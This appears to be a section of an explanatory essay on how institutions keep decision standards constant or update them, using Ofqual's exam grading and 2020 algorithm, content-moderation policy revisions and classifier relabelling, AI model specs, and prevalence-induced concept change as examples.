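A system needs the judgments themselves to follow a new reading of a statute. If a lawyer has marked the decision that changed the precedent, an operator can retrieve it and attach it to the statute from the date of the decision. If the reading shifted gradually over many ordinary judgments, there is no single decision to retrieve, so the operator has to retrain the system on recent cases.

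## School examinations in England: holding the standard still on purpose

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has a legal duty to keep its standard the same, unlike courts, which have to follow a new statute even when it makes their old judgments a poor guide. Most pupils in England take GCSEs at 16, graded from 9 down to 1, and many take A levels at 18, graded from A* down to E. Universities and employers use these grades to choose between people who sat exams in different years. If an A became easier to get one year, that year's applicants would have an unearned advantage over those from the year before.

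### Predicting grades before setting boundaries

Exam boards write new questions every year, and some papers are harder than others, so a fixed pass mark would not keep the standard constant. The boards instead set grade boundaries after marking, using an approach called comparable outcomes. Under this approach, if this year's students resemble an earlier year's, their results should be similar too.

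Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how exam boards predict results. For A levels, the boards take students from a reference year, sort them into ten groups by their average GCSE grade, and record each group's A level results. In one of Ofqual's examples, 78.6% of the top tenth and 6.7% of the fifth tenth got an A or better. If a subject draws half its students from each of these two groups, the predicted share with an A or better is 0.5 × 78.6% + 0.5 × 6.7%, or about 43%. If the top group makes up 60% of the students the next year, the prediction rises to about 50%. The board then finds the mark that about half the students reached, and senior examiners read work around that mark before the board sets the grade boundary. GCSE predictions work the same way, except that pupils are sorted by their results in tests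 taken at age 11.

In the notation used for the lender, x is a student's earlier results and y is the new grade. The prediction keeps p(y|x) as it was in the reference year, so the share of students who get each grade changes only when p(x) does. In effect, the method treats every change in results as covariate shift.

This protects students from changes that have nothing to do with them. When a qualification changes, results usually dip because teachers don't know the new version well and past papers are scarce. Results then recover over the next few years, a pattern called the sawtooth effect. Without the predictions, the first students to sit a new exam would get worse grades because of the year they were born.

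The method also cancels out real improvement. Suppose better maths teaching in secondary schools raises every pupil's GCSE mark by five. The pupils' results at 11 are unchanged, so the prediction stays the same and the boundary goes up by five marks. The board can't tell from the marks alone whether the pupils got better or the paper got easier. Senior examiners might notice the improvement, but it would be small, and they would be comparing answers to different questions.

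### The National Reference Test

Ofqual's remedy is an anchor set, the National Reference Test, which a sample of pupils in their GCSE year has taken in English or maths every February and March since 2017. The test stays consistent while the pupils change, unlike re-judging, in which different judges assess the same cases. According to Ofqual's *Ten things you need to know about the National Reference Test* (2020), each pupil answers only some of the questions, and their answers are combined into a national result. Neither pupils nor schools get results of their own, so schools have little reason to prepare for the test.

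The table shows the estimated share of pupils who would reach a grade if it meant what it meant in 2017.

| Year | Maths, grade 7 or above | English, grade 4 or above | Effect on GCSE grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.9% | 69.9% | Baseline |
| 2020 | 24.1% | 67.7% | More high grades in maths |
| 2022 | 21.0% | 65.3% | None |
| 2024 | 22.4% | 65.1% | None |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 67.0% | None |
| 2026 | 23.9% | 66.1% | More high grades in maths |

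The evidence has changed grades twice. In 2020, Ofqual raised the predicted share of maths pupils at grade 7 or above by 1.4 percentage points, and the share at grade 4 or above by 1.0 (Ofqual, *NRT Annual Statement 2020*, 2020). No exams took place that summer, so the adjustment went into the algorithm described below. In 2026, Ofqual told the boards to set lower maths boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. Whittaker (2026), in *GCSE results day 2026*, calls this the first time the test directly influenced grades, which is right if only years with exams count. The share of maths results at grade 7 or above rose from 21.5% to 22.3%.

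In 2019 Ofqual attributed the rise in maths to the sawtooth effect, since the baseline came from the first year of a new GCSE. By 2022 the maths result had fallen below its 2020 level, but Ofqual's *NRT annual statement 2022* (2022) explains that lowering grades would have contradicted the policy of grading generously after the pandemic. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2024* (2024) gives two reasons for not adjusting maths grades that year. The result was similar to that of 2019, when Ofqual had refused to act, and the rise since 2017 was significant only at the 5% level, while Ofqual looks for 1%. That rise was 2.5 points, so a real improvement of a point or two could easily go undetected.

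Ofqual says it treats rises and falls alike, but it has never acted on the fall in English. English results at grade 4 were below their 2017 level in both 2024 and 2026, and both differences were significant at 1%. Ofqual argues in its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) that the results don't yet show a clear and sustained decline. They did recover somewhat in 2025. However, the maths results fell sharply after 2020 and were no higher in 2026 than in 2020.

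The anchor may also be moving slightly. Pupils who took the test in 2026 reported trying less hard and caring less about how they did than those in 2017. Ofqual estimates that this may explain part of the fall in English but not most of it, and it can't explain a rise in maths. An institution that asked its reviewers to decide the same test cases every year could have a similar problem once they stopped taking the exercise seriously.

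### Calculating grades without exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. The education secretary then directed Ofqual, as far as possible, to maintain standards and to ensure that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". In an ordinary year, meeting one of these aims mostly meets the other. With no exam papers to mark, Ofqual could aim directly only at a similar distribution of grades.

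Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would probably have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. At A level, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have penalised the cautious ones.

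Ofqual trusted the rankings more. In earlier research, only about half of teachers' estimated grades were exactly right, but their correlation with the real grades was 0.76 to 0.85. The algorithm therefore used statistics to decide how many of each grade a school would get, and the teachers' ranking to decide who got them. For each grade, the predicted share of a school's students who would get that grade or better was

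P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of students at the school who reached the grade in earlier years, which for most A levels meant 2017 to 2019. The national table of earlier and later results gives q, the share of this year's students expected to reach the grade, and p, the same figure for the school's past students. The difference q − p raises the school's record if this year's students had better GCSEs than its past students, and lowers it if they had worse ones. The formula multiplies this adjustment by r, the share of students with GCSE results on file in whichever period has the lower share, so the adjustment counts in full only if every student has them.

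In a school that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 42.7% of past students had a B or better. Their GCSEs predicted 38.3%, and the new students' GCSEs predicted 43.7%. With r at 0.89, the result is

42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%

The school had 35 students, so the top 17 in the ranking got a B or better. Finally, the boards moved the grade cut-offs nationwide so that the totals would match the national prediction.

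### A student at a school with no recent top grades

At an invented school, 60 students sat A-level physics in the three years before 2020, and none got above a B. Twenty students are due to sit it in 2020. One has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers rank her first and predict an A*. All the other students, past and present, are in the sixth tenth. Every student has GCSE results on file, so r is 1.

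In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.2% in the sixth tenth. In a class of 20, having one student from the top tenth instead of the sixth raises the expected share of A* grades by (36.1% − 0.2%)/20, or 1.8 percentage points. For A or better, the shares are 78.6% and 3.8%, so the expected share rises by 3.7 points. Since c is zero for both grades, P is 1.8% for A* and 3.7% for A or better. In a class of 20, that is 0.36 and 0.75 of a student, which round to no A* grades and one A.

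The student gets the A, assuming the national adjustment doesn't change her grade. If one of the 60 past students had got an A*, c for that grade would have been 1.7%. P would then have been 3.5%, or 0.69 of a student, and she would have got an A*.

She would do worse if her GCSEs had been like her classmates' and she had improved since. Then q equals p, the predicted share of As is zero, and the best grade anyone in the class can get is a B. Even if her teachers had seen two years of outstanding work, they could only rank her first, and she would still get a B.

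Improving schools had a similar problem. Ofqual considered projecting each school's trend forward but decided that trends were too unreliable. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. Projecting only the upward trends would have favoured those schools over all the others, based on an improvement that might not have happened.

### The exception for small groups

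A school's record means little if only a handful of students took the subject. Ofqual measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of n₁, the number of students in 2020, and n₂, the number in the earlier years:

N = 2 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

When N was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. When N was above 15, the algorithm did not use those grades. In between, it combined the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − N)/10. The invented physics class has an N of 30, so its teachers' grades had no weight. If the class had had 4 students in 2020 and 12 before, N would have been 6 and the teachers' grades would have had 90% of the weight.

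Because teachers graded generously, this favoured subjects that few students take. The share of A grades or better rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and by 0.8 in maths. The difference is clearest among students who took both maths and further maths, which usually has much smaller classes. In 2019, 73% of them got a higher grade in maths than in further maths, but in 2020 only 57% did.

Ofqual had foreseen the leniency. It could have kept the national totals down by grading students in large groups more harshly, but it judged this unfair to them and let the totals rise.

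### Who lost grades, and how accurate the model was

The algorithm put 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, below the teacher's grade. It lowered 3.5% by two grades or more and raised only about 2%. Even so, the share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, up from 25.2% in 2019.

That rise was uneven. The share went up by 4.7 points at independent schools (from 43.9% to 48.6%) and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges (from 20.5% to 20.8%). Ofqual notes that such changes differ between types of school every year, but the previous year's ranged only from −1.9 to +0.8 points. Small classes at independent schools probably explain much of the gap. Ofqual also compared students by background and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. That comparison used group averages, which can stay the same when the best student at a weak school loses a grade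 and a student from a similar background elsewhere gains one.

Before using the model, Ofqual tested it on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries in the subject. At GCSE, it met the same 90% threshold in 12 of 22 subjects, and the figure reached 99% in English and maths.

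Getting within one grade is an easy target, since giving every A-level student in 2019 a B would have achieved it 68% of the time. A difference of one grade can also lose someone a university place. Ofqual also reported how often the model got the grade exactly right, and found the range similar to how often ordinary marking results in the grade a senior examiner would give. However, Ofqual tested the model on the assumption that teachers had ranked their students correctly, so its real accuracy in 2020 was probably lower. A marking error is also easier to correct than an error by the model, because someone can read the paper again.

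On 17 August, within a week of the A-level results, Ofqual announced that students would get the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to GCSE students, whose results came out three days later.

### Back towards 2019

The table shows the share of top A-level grades in England. The final 2020 figures were at least as high as the row for teachers' grades, because students kept their calculated grade if it was higher.

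| | A* | A* or A |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% |
| 2020, algorithm | 8.9% | 27.6% |
| 2020, teachers' grades | 13.9% | 37.7% |
| 2023 | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 9.3% | 27.6% |
| 2025 | 9.4% | 28.2% |
| 2026 | 9.6% | 28.3% |

The government cancelled exams again in 2021, and teachers decided the grades. Exams returned in 2022, when Ofqual aimed for results midway between those of 2019 and 2021. Returning immediately to the old grade distribution would have treated that year's students much more harshly than those just before them. Ofqual brought results nearer to pre-pandemic norms in 2023, and top grades have climbed since (Whittaker, 2026, *A-level results 2026*).

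Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told the PA news agency that the standard had "held constant" since 2023 and credited the 2025 rise in top grades to a "smaller, smarter cohort" (The Independent, 2025). In 2026 the number of 18-year-olds grew by 4.3%, yet the share of top grades rose slightly. Ofqual's *A Level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) attributes most of that rise to maths, where a slightly stronger group of students got more top grades. Maths accounts for about one in eight results, so its half-point rise adds about 0.06 points to the overall share, more than half of the 0.1-point increase.

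Outsiders can't easily check whether students really are stronger, because A levels have no reference test. GCSE results, the usual measure, were also inflated during the pandemic. Most students who took A levels in 2023 had GCSE grades from 2021, which would have predicted too many top A-level grades if taken at face value. Ranking students only against their own year group would remove that inflation, but it would also hide any real improvement in the group as a whole.

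### Keeping the distribution or keeping the criterion

A grade's criterion is what a student's work has to show to earn that grade. When exams are held, the comparable outcomes method uses a distribution of grades to set each boundary, but every paper with enough marks gets the grade, whoever wrote it. The 2020 algorithm also used a distribution, but there was no student work to compare with a criterion.

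At St George's, Collier changed an applicant's race and sex and left everything else alone. We can apply the same test here by changing only a student's school. In an exam year, the same paper gets the same grade at either school. In the physics example, moving the same student to an otherwise identical school with one past A* raises her grade from A to A*.

Ofqual had good reasons not to use teachers' grades unchanged. Thousands of schools had each applied their own idea of an A, so students at generous schools would have overtaken equally good ones at cautious schools. Unchanged grades would also have put the students of 2019 at a disadvantage when they competed with those of 2020 for the same places and jobs. In Ofqual's consultation, 54% of respondents supported giving more weight to the statistics than to teachers' grades. Ofqual also recognised that grades that were too low would do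 more harm than grades that were too high, and it offered autumn exams to anyone unhappy with their result.

These arguments strongly support correcting generous grades, but they give weaker support for letting a school's past results limit its best student's grade. Ofqual refused to predict each student's grade from their own earlier results, partly because that might amount to profiling. Predicting it from the results of older students at the same school raises much the same objection. The boards could have kept the model for most students and had someone review the coursework and mock exams of those it marked down because their school had no record of high grades. With results due in August, they would have had time for only a few of these reviews.

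The operator of an AI system makes a similar choice by tuning it to reproduce last year's approval rate. In year one, the invented lender approves 80% of strong applications and 20% of the others. If strong applications rise from 50% to 70% of the total, the same standard raises overall approvals from 50% to 62%. An operator who raises the cut-off to bring approvals back to 50% rejects, for every 100 applications, 12 that the lender would have approved a year earlier, and the overall approval rate does not show this change.

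## Content moderation: when the written rules are revised

Unlike Ofqual, which keeps its standard fixed while the exam papers change, social media companies keep revising their standards, so a post that broke the rules last month may be acceptable today. Meta (2024) lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. Because the companies publish the new wording, nobody has to infer a change from a run of odd decisions, as Lahav and Siegelman tried to do with federal judges. The difficulty is working out which old decisions conflict with the new wording and getting an AI system to stop copying them.

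### Meta's January 2025 revision

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revised this policy again and renamed it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the changes from the old wording. The policy covers attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. It puts the most serious attacks in tier 1 and the rest in tier 2.

| Content about a protected group | Old public rules | New public rules |
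|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial | Banned, tier 1 | Banned, tier 1 |
| Calling the whole group thieves | Banned, tier 1 | Banned, tier 2 |
| Claiming that the group does not exist | Banned, tier 1 | Rule deleted |
| Alleging mental illness because of gender or sexual orientation | Banned, tier 2 | Allowed |
| Calling for people to be kept out of sports or restrooms because of their gender | Banned, tier 2 | Allowed |
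| Saying "I hate" the group | Banned, tier 2 | Example deleted |

Most of the changes loosened the rules, but a few made them stricter, or at least more explicit. For example, Meta revised its definition of political exclusion to include calls to imprison a group.

Meta added the sports exception to its public rules in January 2025, but its reviewers already had unpublished guidance to allow calls for exclusion from sports. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes this guidance in its ruling *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). The guidance allowed similar calls about bathrooms only when a reviewer had passed the post to a specialist team. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions could therefore have learned the sports exception before the public could read it.

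The Board also judged two posts from 2024 under both versions of the rules. One showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a race. Both captions described the person as male. All members agreed that the posts complied with the new rules. The majority thought the posts had complied with the old rules too, but a minority thought both had broken the bans on denying a group's existence and on calling for exclusion. The members therefore disagreed about whether the revision had changed the status of these posts.

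Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, whenever someone posted it. An AI moderator therefore needs only the latest version, whereas a system predicting court judgments may have to retrieve an older law by date. But nothing prompts a new decision on posts that Meta has already removed, so they stay in the decision records as violations, including those that Meta would leave up today.

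### From guidelines to labels to a classifier

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms have usually automated moderation. Policy experts write guidelines, human reviewers use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the guidelines. If a few reviewers misread a rule, the many correct labels outweigh their mistakes.

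After a revision, the same averaging biases the classifier towards the old rule. If reviewers removed 900 posts that made a certain claim and then allowed the next 100 under new guidelines, a classifier trained on all 1,000 would give the next such post a 90% chance of breaking the rules. Relabelling the whole archive would fix this, but Palla and colleagues note that it is often impractical.

Discarding old labels would be wasteful, because most revisions leave most rules unchanged. Meta's old labels for slurs and Holocaust denial are presumably still correct. A company that discarded its labels with each of Meta's 25 versions would have had, on average, about three months of data to train on.

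### Measuring the revision before enforcing it

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a reference set of posts when it revises a rule. The company's most experienced specialists label the posts, and every label is tied to a fixed version of the policy. When a rule is revised, the specialists label the same posts again under the new policy. The team charts how many posts moved from each old label to each new one before it changes how reviewers and models enforce the rules. It then tests every reviewer team and model against the new labels.

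This is the re-judging method researchers used on old biopsy slides, but Pinterest applies it before the new standard takes effect. If the chart shows that a clause meant to catch sexual advertising also catches breastfeeding photos, the company can rewrite the clause before any of those photos are removed. Tian and colleagues publish no figures for an actual revision, so outsiders can't tell how large the effects usually are.

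The raw counts can also mislead, because the reference set deliberately contains many rare and borderline posts. Suppose half of 1,000 reference posts break the old rule. Under the new rule, specialists clear 10% of these and flag 2% of the others. Violations fall from 500 to 460, so the new rule looks more lenient. But if only 1% of posts on the whole platform broke the old rule and the same rates applied, violations per 100,000 posts would rise from 1,000 to 2,880, because 100 posts would be cleared and 1,980 others flagged.

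The second figure is probably too high, because ordinary posts are much less likely to change status than the borderline ones in the reference set. A better estimate would measure the change separately for each kind of post and weight it by how common that kind is. Pinterest already sorts its images into 256 groups and compares each group's share of the reference set with its share of the platform, so it has the necessary weights.

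Specialists, like pathologists, are not perfectly consistent, so having them relabel part of the set under the old policy would show how much of the change in labels is noise. If the set has too few examples of what a new clause covers, the team should add some before relabelling.

Pinterest also uses the same set to check for changes unrelated to policy. It periodically reruns the same model and prompt on the same version of the set. If the results differ from last time, the likely cause is an engineering fault. It also tests the model on newly added posts, where a drop in the model's performance suggests that users have started posting different material.

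### Relabelling only the affected cases

The reference set shows how much has changed but leaves the rest of the archive as it was. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that makes the archive easier to repair. The system looks up past decisions each time instead of training a classifier on them.

A language model first turns a new post into a structured summary that includes the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases. Each of these cases counts as one vote for its label if its similarity to the new post passes a threshold set for that case. The new post gets the label with the most votes. If no case passes its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

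After a revision, moderators use keywords and example posts to search the library for affected cases, then relabel them without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, each rated at one of four risk levels. They simulated a revision with four new exemptions, such as one for factual statements about a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

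Averaged over the four risk levels, the system's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. We would expect about the same drop from a model that had not been updated for the revision. If its answers stayed the same, it would still be right on about 77% of the four fifths of posts whose labels did not change, or 62% of all posts. It would also be right on up to another 5% of all posts, where its old mistakes happened to match the new labels. The trained model therefore probably never learned from the new labels, while the case library contained them. The experiment is good evidence for relabelling, but it doesn't show that looking up cases works better than retraining a model on the same corrected labels.

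It also seems to have updated every affected case, since the researchers knew which ones they were. In practice, moderators would miss some. If they found 70% of the affected cases and missed the rest at random, a post whose 16 neighbours were all affected would still get the new label about 93% of the time. But a search based on similarity will tend to miss whole clusters of similar cases, and posts near those clusters would keep getting the old label.

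Relabelling can also unbalance the library. When Lu and colleagues built a library with eight times as many cases of the most common label as of the rarest, the system's F-score fell from 83.8 to 69.3 out of 100. An exemption that moves thousands of cases from high risk to low risk could have a similar effect, so moderators may need to add new high-risk cases at the same time.

Searching is unnecessary if the archive records why each case got its label. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) presents a method for rules that a computer can execute. Software compares the old and new rules to find the conditions that changed, then looks up which past decisions depended on them. If a bank lowers its limit for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between those amounts can change status. The method keeps the labels it can prove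 are still right, recalculates others where it can, and sends unclear cases to a person. It then updates the model with the corrected labels and a sample of the unchanged ones.

In tests on financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data, the method reprocessed 14.7% of old records and took 179 seconds per update, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. It selected 94.6% of the affected records, so roughly one in twenty of them presumably kept an outdated label. Its accuracy was 92.3%.

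Lamaakal did not test the method on moderation, where rules are rarely executable, but a platform could still copy part of it by recording the clause behind every removal. With such records, Meta could have retrieved every post removed under its rule against denying a group's existence after deleting that rule, and checked whether each post broke another one. This works well when a rule gets looser, because only removed posts can change status. When a rule gets stricter, the platform still has to search for the affected posts, because reviewers allowed them and no clause was recorded.

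### Giving the model the current rules

A third remedy is to give the model the current rules with each post, instead of storing the standard in labels. An operator can then update this policy-conditioned model by editing the text of the rules. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt" when the model is a general-purpose language model. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, to take a written policy and a piece of content and judge whether the content breaks the policy.

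The new rules can take effect within seconds, but so can unintended changes. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy and asked it to sort 2,115 requests for music playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. Accuracy was highest when the policy used bullet points and headings, and lowest when it was wordy. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same overall accuracy, 78.9% and 79.0%, but did better on different categories, so such edits alone would have changed the decision for some users.

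Palla and colleagues recommend logging every edit to the prompt and the reason for it. An operator could also run each edited prompt on a reference set like Pinterest's and count how many decisions change. If a supposedly cosmetic edit changes 3% of them, the operator has changed the standard in practice.

### Same image, different policy

A policy-conditioned model is useful only if it changes its decision when the rules change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether models do this, using 2,000 questions that pair 265 images with different policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a family platform's policy bans. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and not under others, so a model that always gives the same answer for an image will often be wrong.

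Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then applied each policy to those facts to get the right answer. For their main measure, Song and colleagues pair questions that cover the same image and type of risk but have different right answers, and give credit only if the model gets both right. They then average the results so that each combination of image and risk counts equally.

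The table separates policies of the kind used to train PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own model, from policies they held back. The other models had no such training.

| | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-back policies | Paired score, familiar | Paired score, held-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52% | 52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 69% | 43 | 48 |
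| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 78% | 45 | 56 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86% | 70% | 74 | 70 |
| People | 88% | 90% | – | – |

GuardReasoner, a model built for safety screening, almost never got both halves of a pair right. A model could match its 52% accuracy while ignoring the policy. The general-purpose models did better, and newer ones may score higher.

Song and colleagues don't report a paired score for people, but we can estimate one by squaring human accuracy, assuming that errors on the two halves of a pair are independent. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, this method comes within 6 points of the actual paired scores. For people, it gives about 77 on the familiar policies and 81 on the others, so PolicyShiftGuard is probably close to human level on the familiar policies and about 10 points behind on the others.

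PolicyShiftGuard owes much of its result to training on pairs. For each image, the researchers used one policy that bans it and one that allows it, and added a penalty of

max(0, m − [s(block | banning policy) − s(block | allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is a margin. The penalty is zero once the banning policy raises the score by at least m. Because the image is the same in both cases, the model can reduce the penalty only by using the policy. Without this term, the average F-score of the larger model fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

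The held-back policies are the better guide to a real revision, because a company can't train on a rule it hasn't written yet. On those policies, PolicyShiftGuard answered 70% of single questions correctly, fewer than Gemini 3 Flash, though it was more consistent on pairs. An operator who relied only on the paired score might choose PolicyShiftGuard for a job where Gemini would make fewer mistakes.

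### What the text leaves open

A program determined the right answers in this test, so every policy had a definite answer for every image, but real policies often leave some cases unclear. Meta deleted "I hate" and "I don't like" from its examples of banned contempt, and its detailed list now covers only expressions suggesting that a group makes people sick. But the policy's introduction still says Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust". A moderator who knew about the deletion would probably conclude that Meta now allows "I hate" followed by the name of a group. A model that receives only the current text has no information about the deletion and might well treat the phrase as contempt.

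Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also deleted an introductory sentence explaining that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote violence offline. The sentence banned nothing by itself, but a model might have relied on it in close cases. Operators could address both problems by giving the model both the old and new text, with the changes marked.

Other gaps existed before the revision. Meta told the Oversight Board that calling a transgender woman male did not break the old rule against denying a group's existence, because denying that a person belongs to a group is different from denying that the group exists. The rule's wording didn't settle this, and a minority of the Board read it the other way. In another decision, on anti-migrant posts, Board members disagreed about whether a German post implied that most immigrants were gang rapists. That disagreement was about what the post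 meant, so rewriting the rule would not have resolved it.

Models also have trouble identifying how rules affect one another. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and records the relations between them. For example, an exception for raising awareness overrides a ban on showing violence. The best of ten models scored 64.8 out of 100 at identifying these relations, and some models designed for safety scored below 7. The models were also unreliable at recognising when they needed more information, such as whether an image was meant for children, and the best score was 64.5. A revision that adds an exception changes the relations between rules, so it may be harder for a model to follow than one that only bans something new.

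Past decisions contain many interpretations that the written policy leaves out. An operator can supply them by giving the model a few similar cases along with the policy, as long as someone has updated the cases' labels under the new rules. If the labels are out of date, the model will probably lean towards the old decisions even with the new rules in its prompt, as the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests.

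Companies could instead write rules that leave less room for interpretation. Palla and colleagues warn that companies may then choose rules because a model can apply them easily, and drop distinctions that matter to users. A ban on a list of words, for instance, is easy to enforce but would also catch people who quote an insult to condemn it.

### The rules AI developers write for their own models

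AI companies face the same problem with their own products. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, and each document has gone through several versions or a complete rewrite. Updating the document doesn't change a model that learned from an earlier version unless the company also retrains the model or puts the new text in its prompt.

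OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec. OpenAI clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle questions that contain a false premise. It also removed outdated guidance for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Before an earlier revision, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it changed some of the text as a result.

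Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they didn't cover. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rewrite as a move away from a simple list of rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) notes that the new document relies more on principles but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

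Little is publicly known about what either company did with training examples labelled under earlier versions. Lamaakal's method would be hard to apply to Anthropic's rewrite, because a general principle doesn't correspond to a particular old rule. According to Azar, Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank possible answers. It could therefore generate the examples and rankings again from the new text instead of asking people to relabel the old ones, an option most platforms lack. But if the model that does the ranking was trained on the old constitution, that training may affect how it applies the new one, and its successor may inherit the effect. This would be a form of lock-in, though there is no public evidence that it has happened.

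Outsiders can test, to some extent, whether a model still follows an old version of the rules. OpenAI released the prompts it used to evaluate models against an earlier Model Spec, and anyone could run them on models from before and after a revision. The prompts would serve as an anchor set, but someone would first have to check each expected answer against the new text. Otherwise, a model that still gave an outdated answer might be marked correct.

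## Ethics review and moral judgement: standards that move without a decision

Meta revises its rules in writing, but a reviewer's threshold can change without any revision, because people tend to judge each case against others they have recently seen. If flagrant violations become rare, cases that used to pass may start to look like violations. The decision records then reflect a stricter standard that nobody chose, and a system trained on them will copy it.

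### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on this effect. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the last 200 dots, this group called more of the in-between colours blue than it had at the start. A second group, for whom the share stayed at 50%, hardly changed its answers.

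In another experiment, closer to an institution's work, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, which let the researchers sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, while those who saw a steady mix did not. Similarly, in an experiment with computer-generated faces, people started to count neutral faces as threats as threatening ones became rare.

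The paper reports the size of these shifts as curves and regression coefficients, so it has no simple figure for how many more proposals the students rejected. For the dots, the curves separate only in the middle of the range, which means people judged the obvious cases as before.

Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect, though only in the dot experiments. It still appeared when they told people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to keep their answers consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the coefficient about 30% smaller but did not remove the effect. That incentive was weak, since most participants could expect to win nothing, and a professional reviewer might try harder. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between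 dots blue.

In the notation used for the lender, the researchers changed only p(x), and p(y|x) moved as a result. The usual correction for covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) stays the same when p(x) changes.

### Judging by rank

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a leading explanation called range-frequency theory. It assumes that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen.

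Suppose colours run from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue). Someone averages each dot's position on this scale with the percentage of other dots it is bluer than, and calls the dot blue if the result is above 50. The equal weighting is only for illustration. If all colours are equally common, a dot at 40 is bluer than 40% of the others, so it averages 40 and counts as purple. If only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than 75% of the others, so its average rises to about 58 and it counts as blue. Similarly, the itching plant proposal is middling while a third of the proposals are worse, but becomes one of the worst once those are gone.

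The theory has some experimental support. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also gained more extreme examples. They add that nobody knows whether the shift lasts or fades once the old mix returns. This matters to an institution because a lasting shift would affect all later batches of records, while a temporary one would affect only one.

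### Feedback can reverse the shift

Research on visual search had found the opposite. When weapons are rare in simulated baggage X-rays, people searching for them miss a larger share and become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Professional baggage screeners and radiologists show the same tendency.

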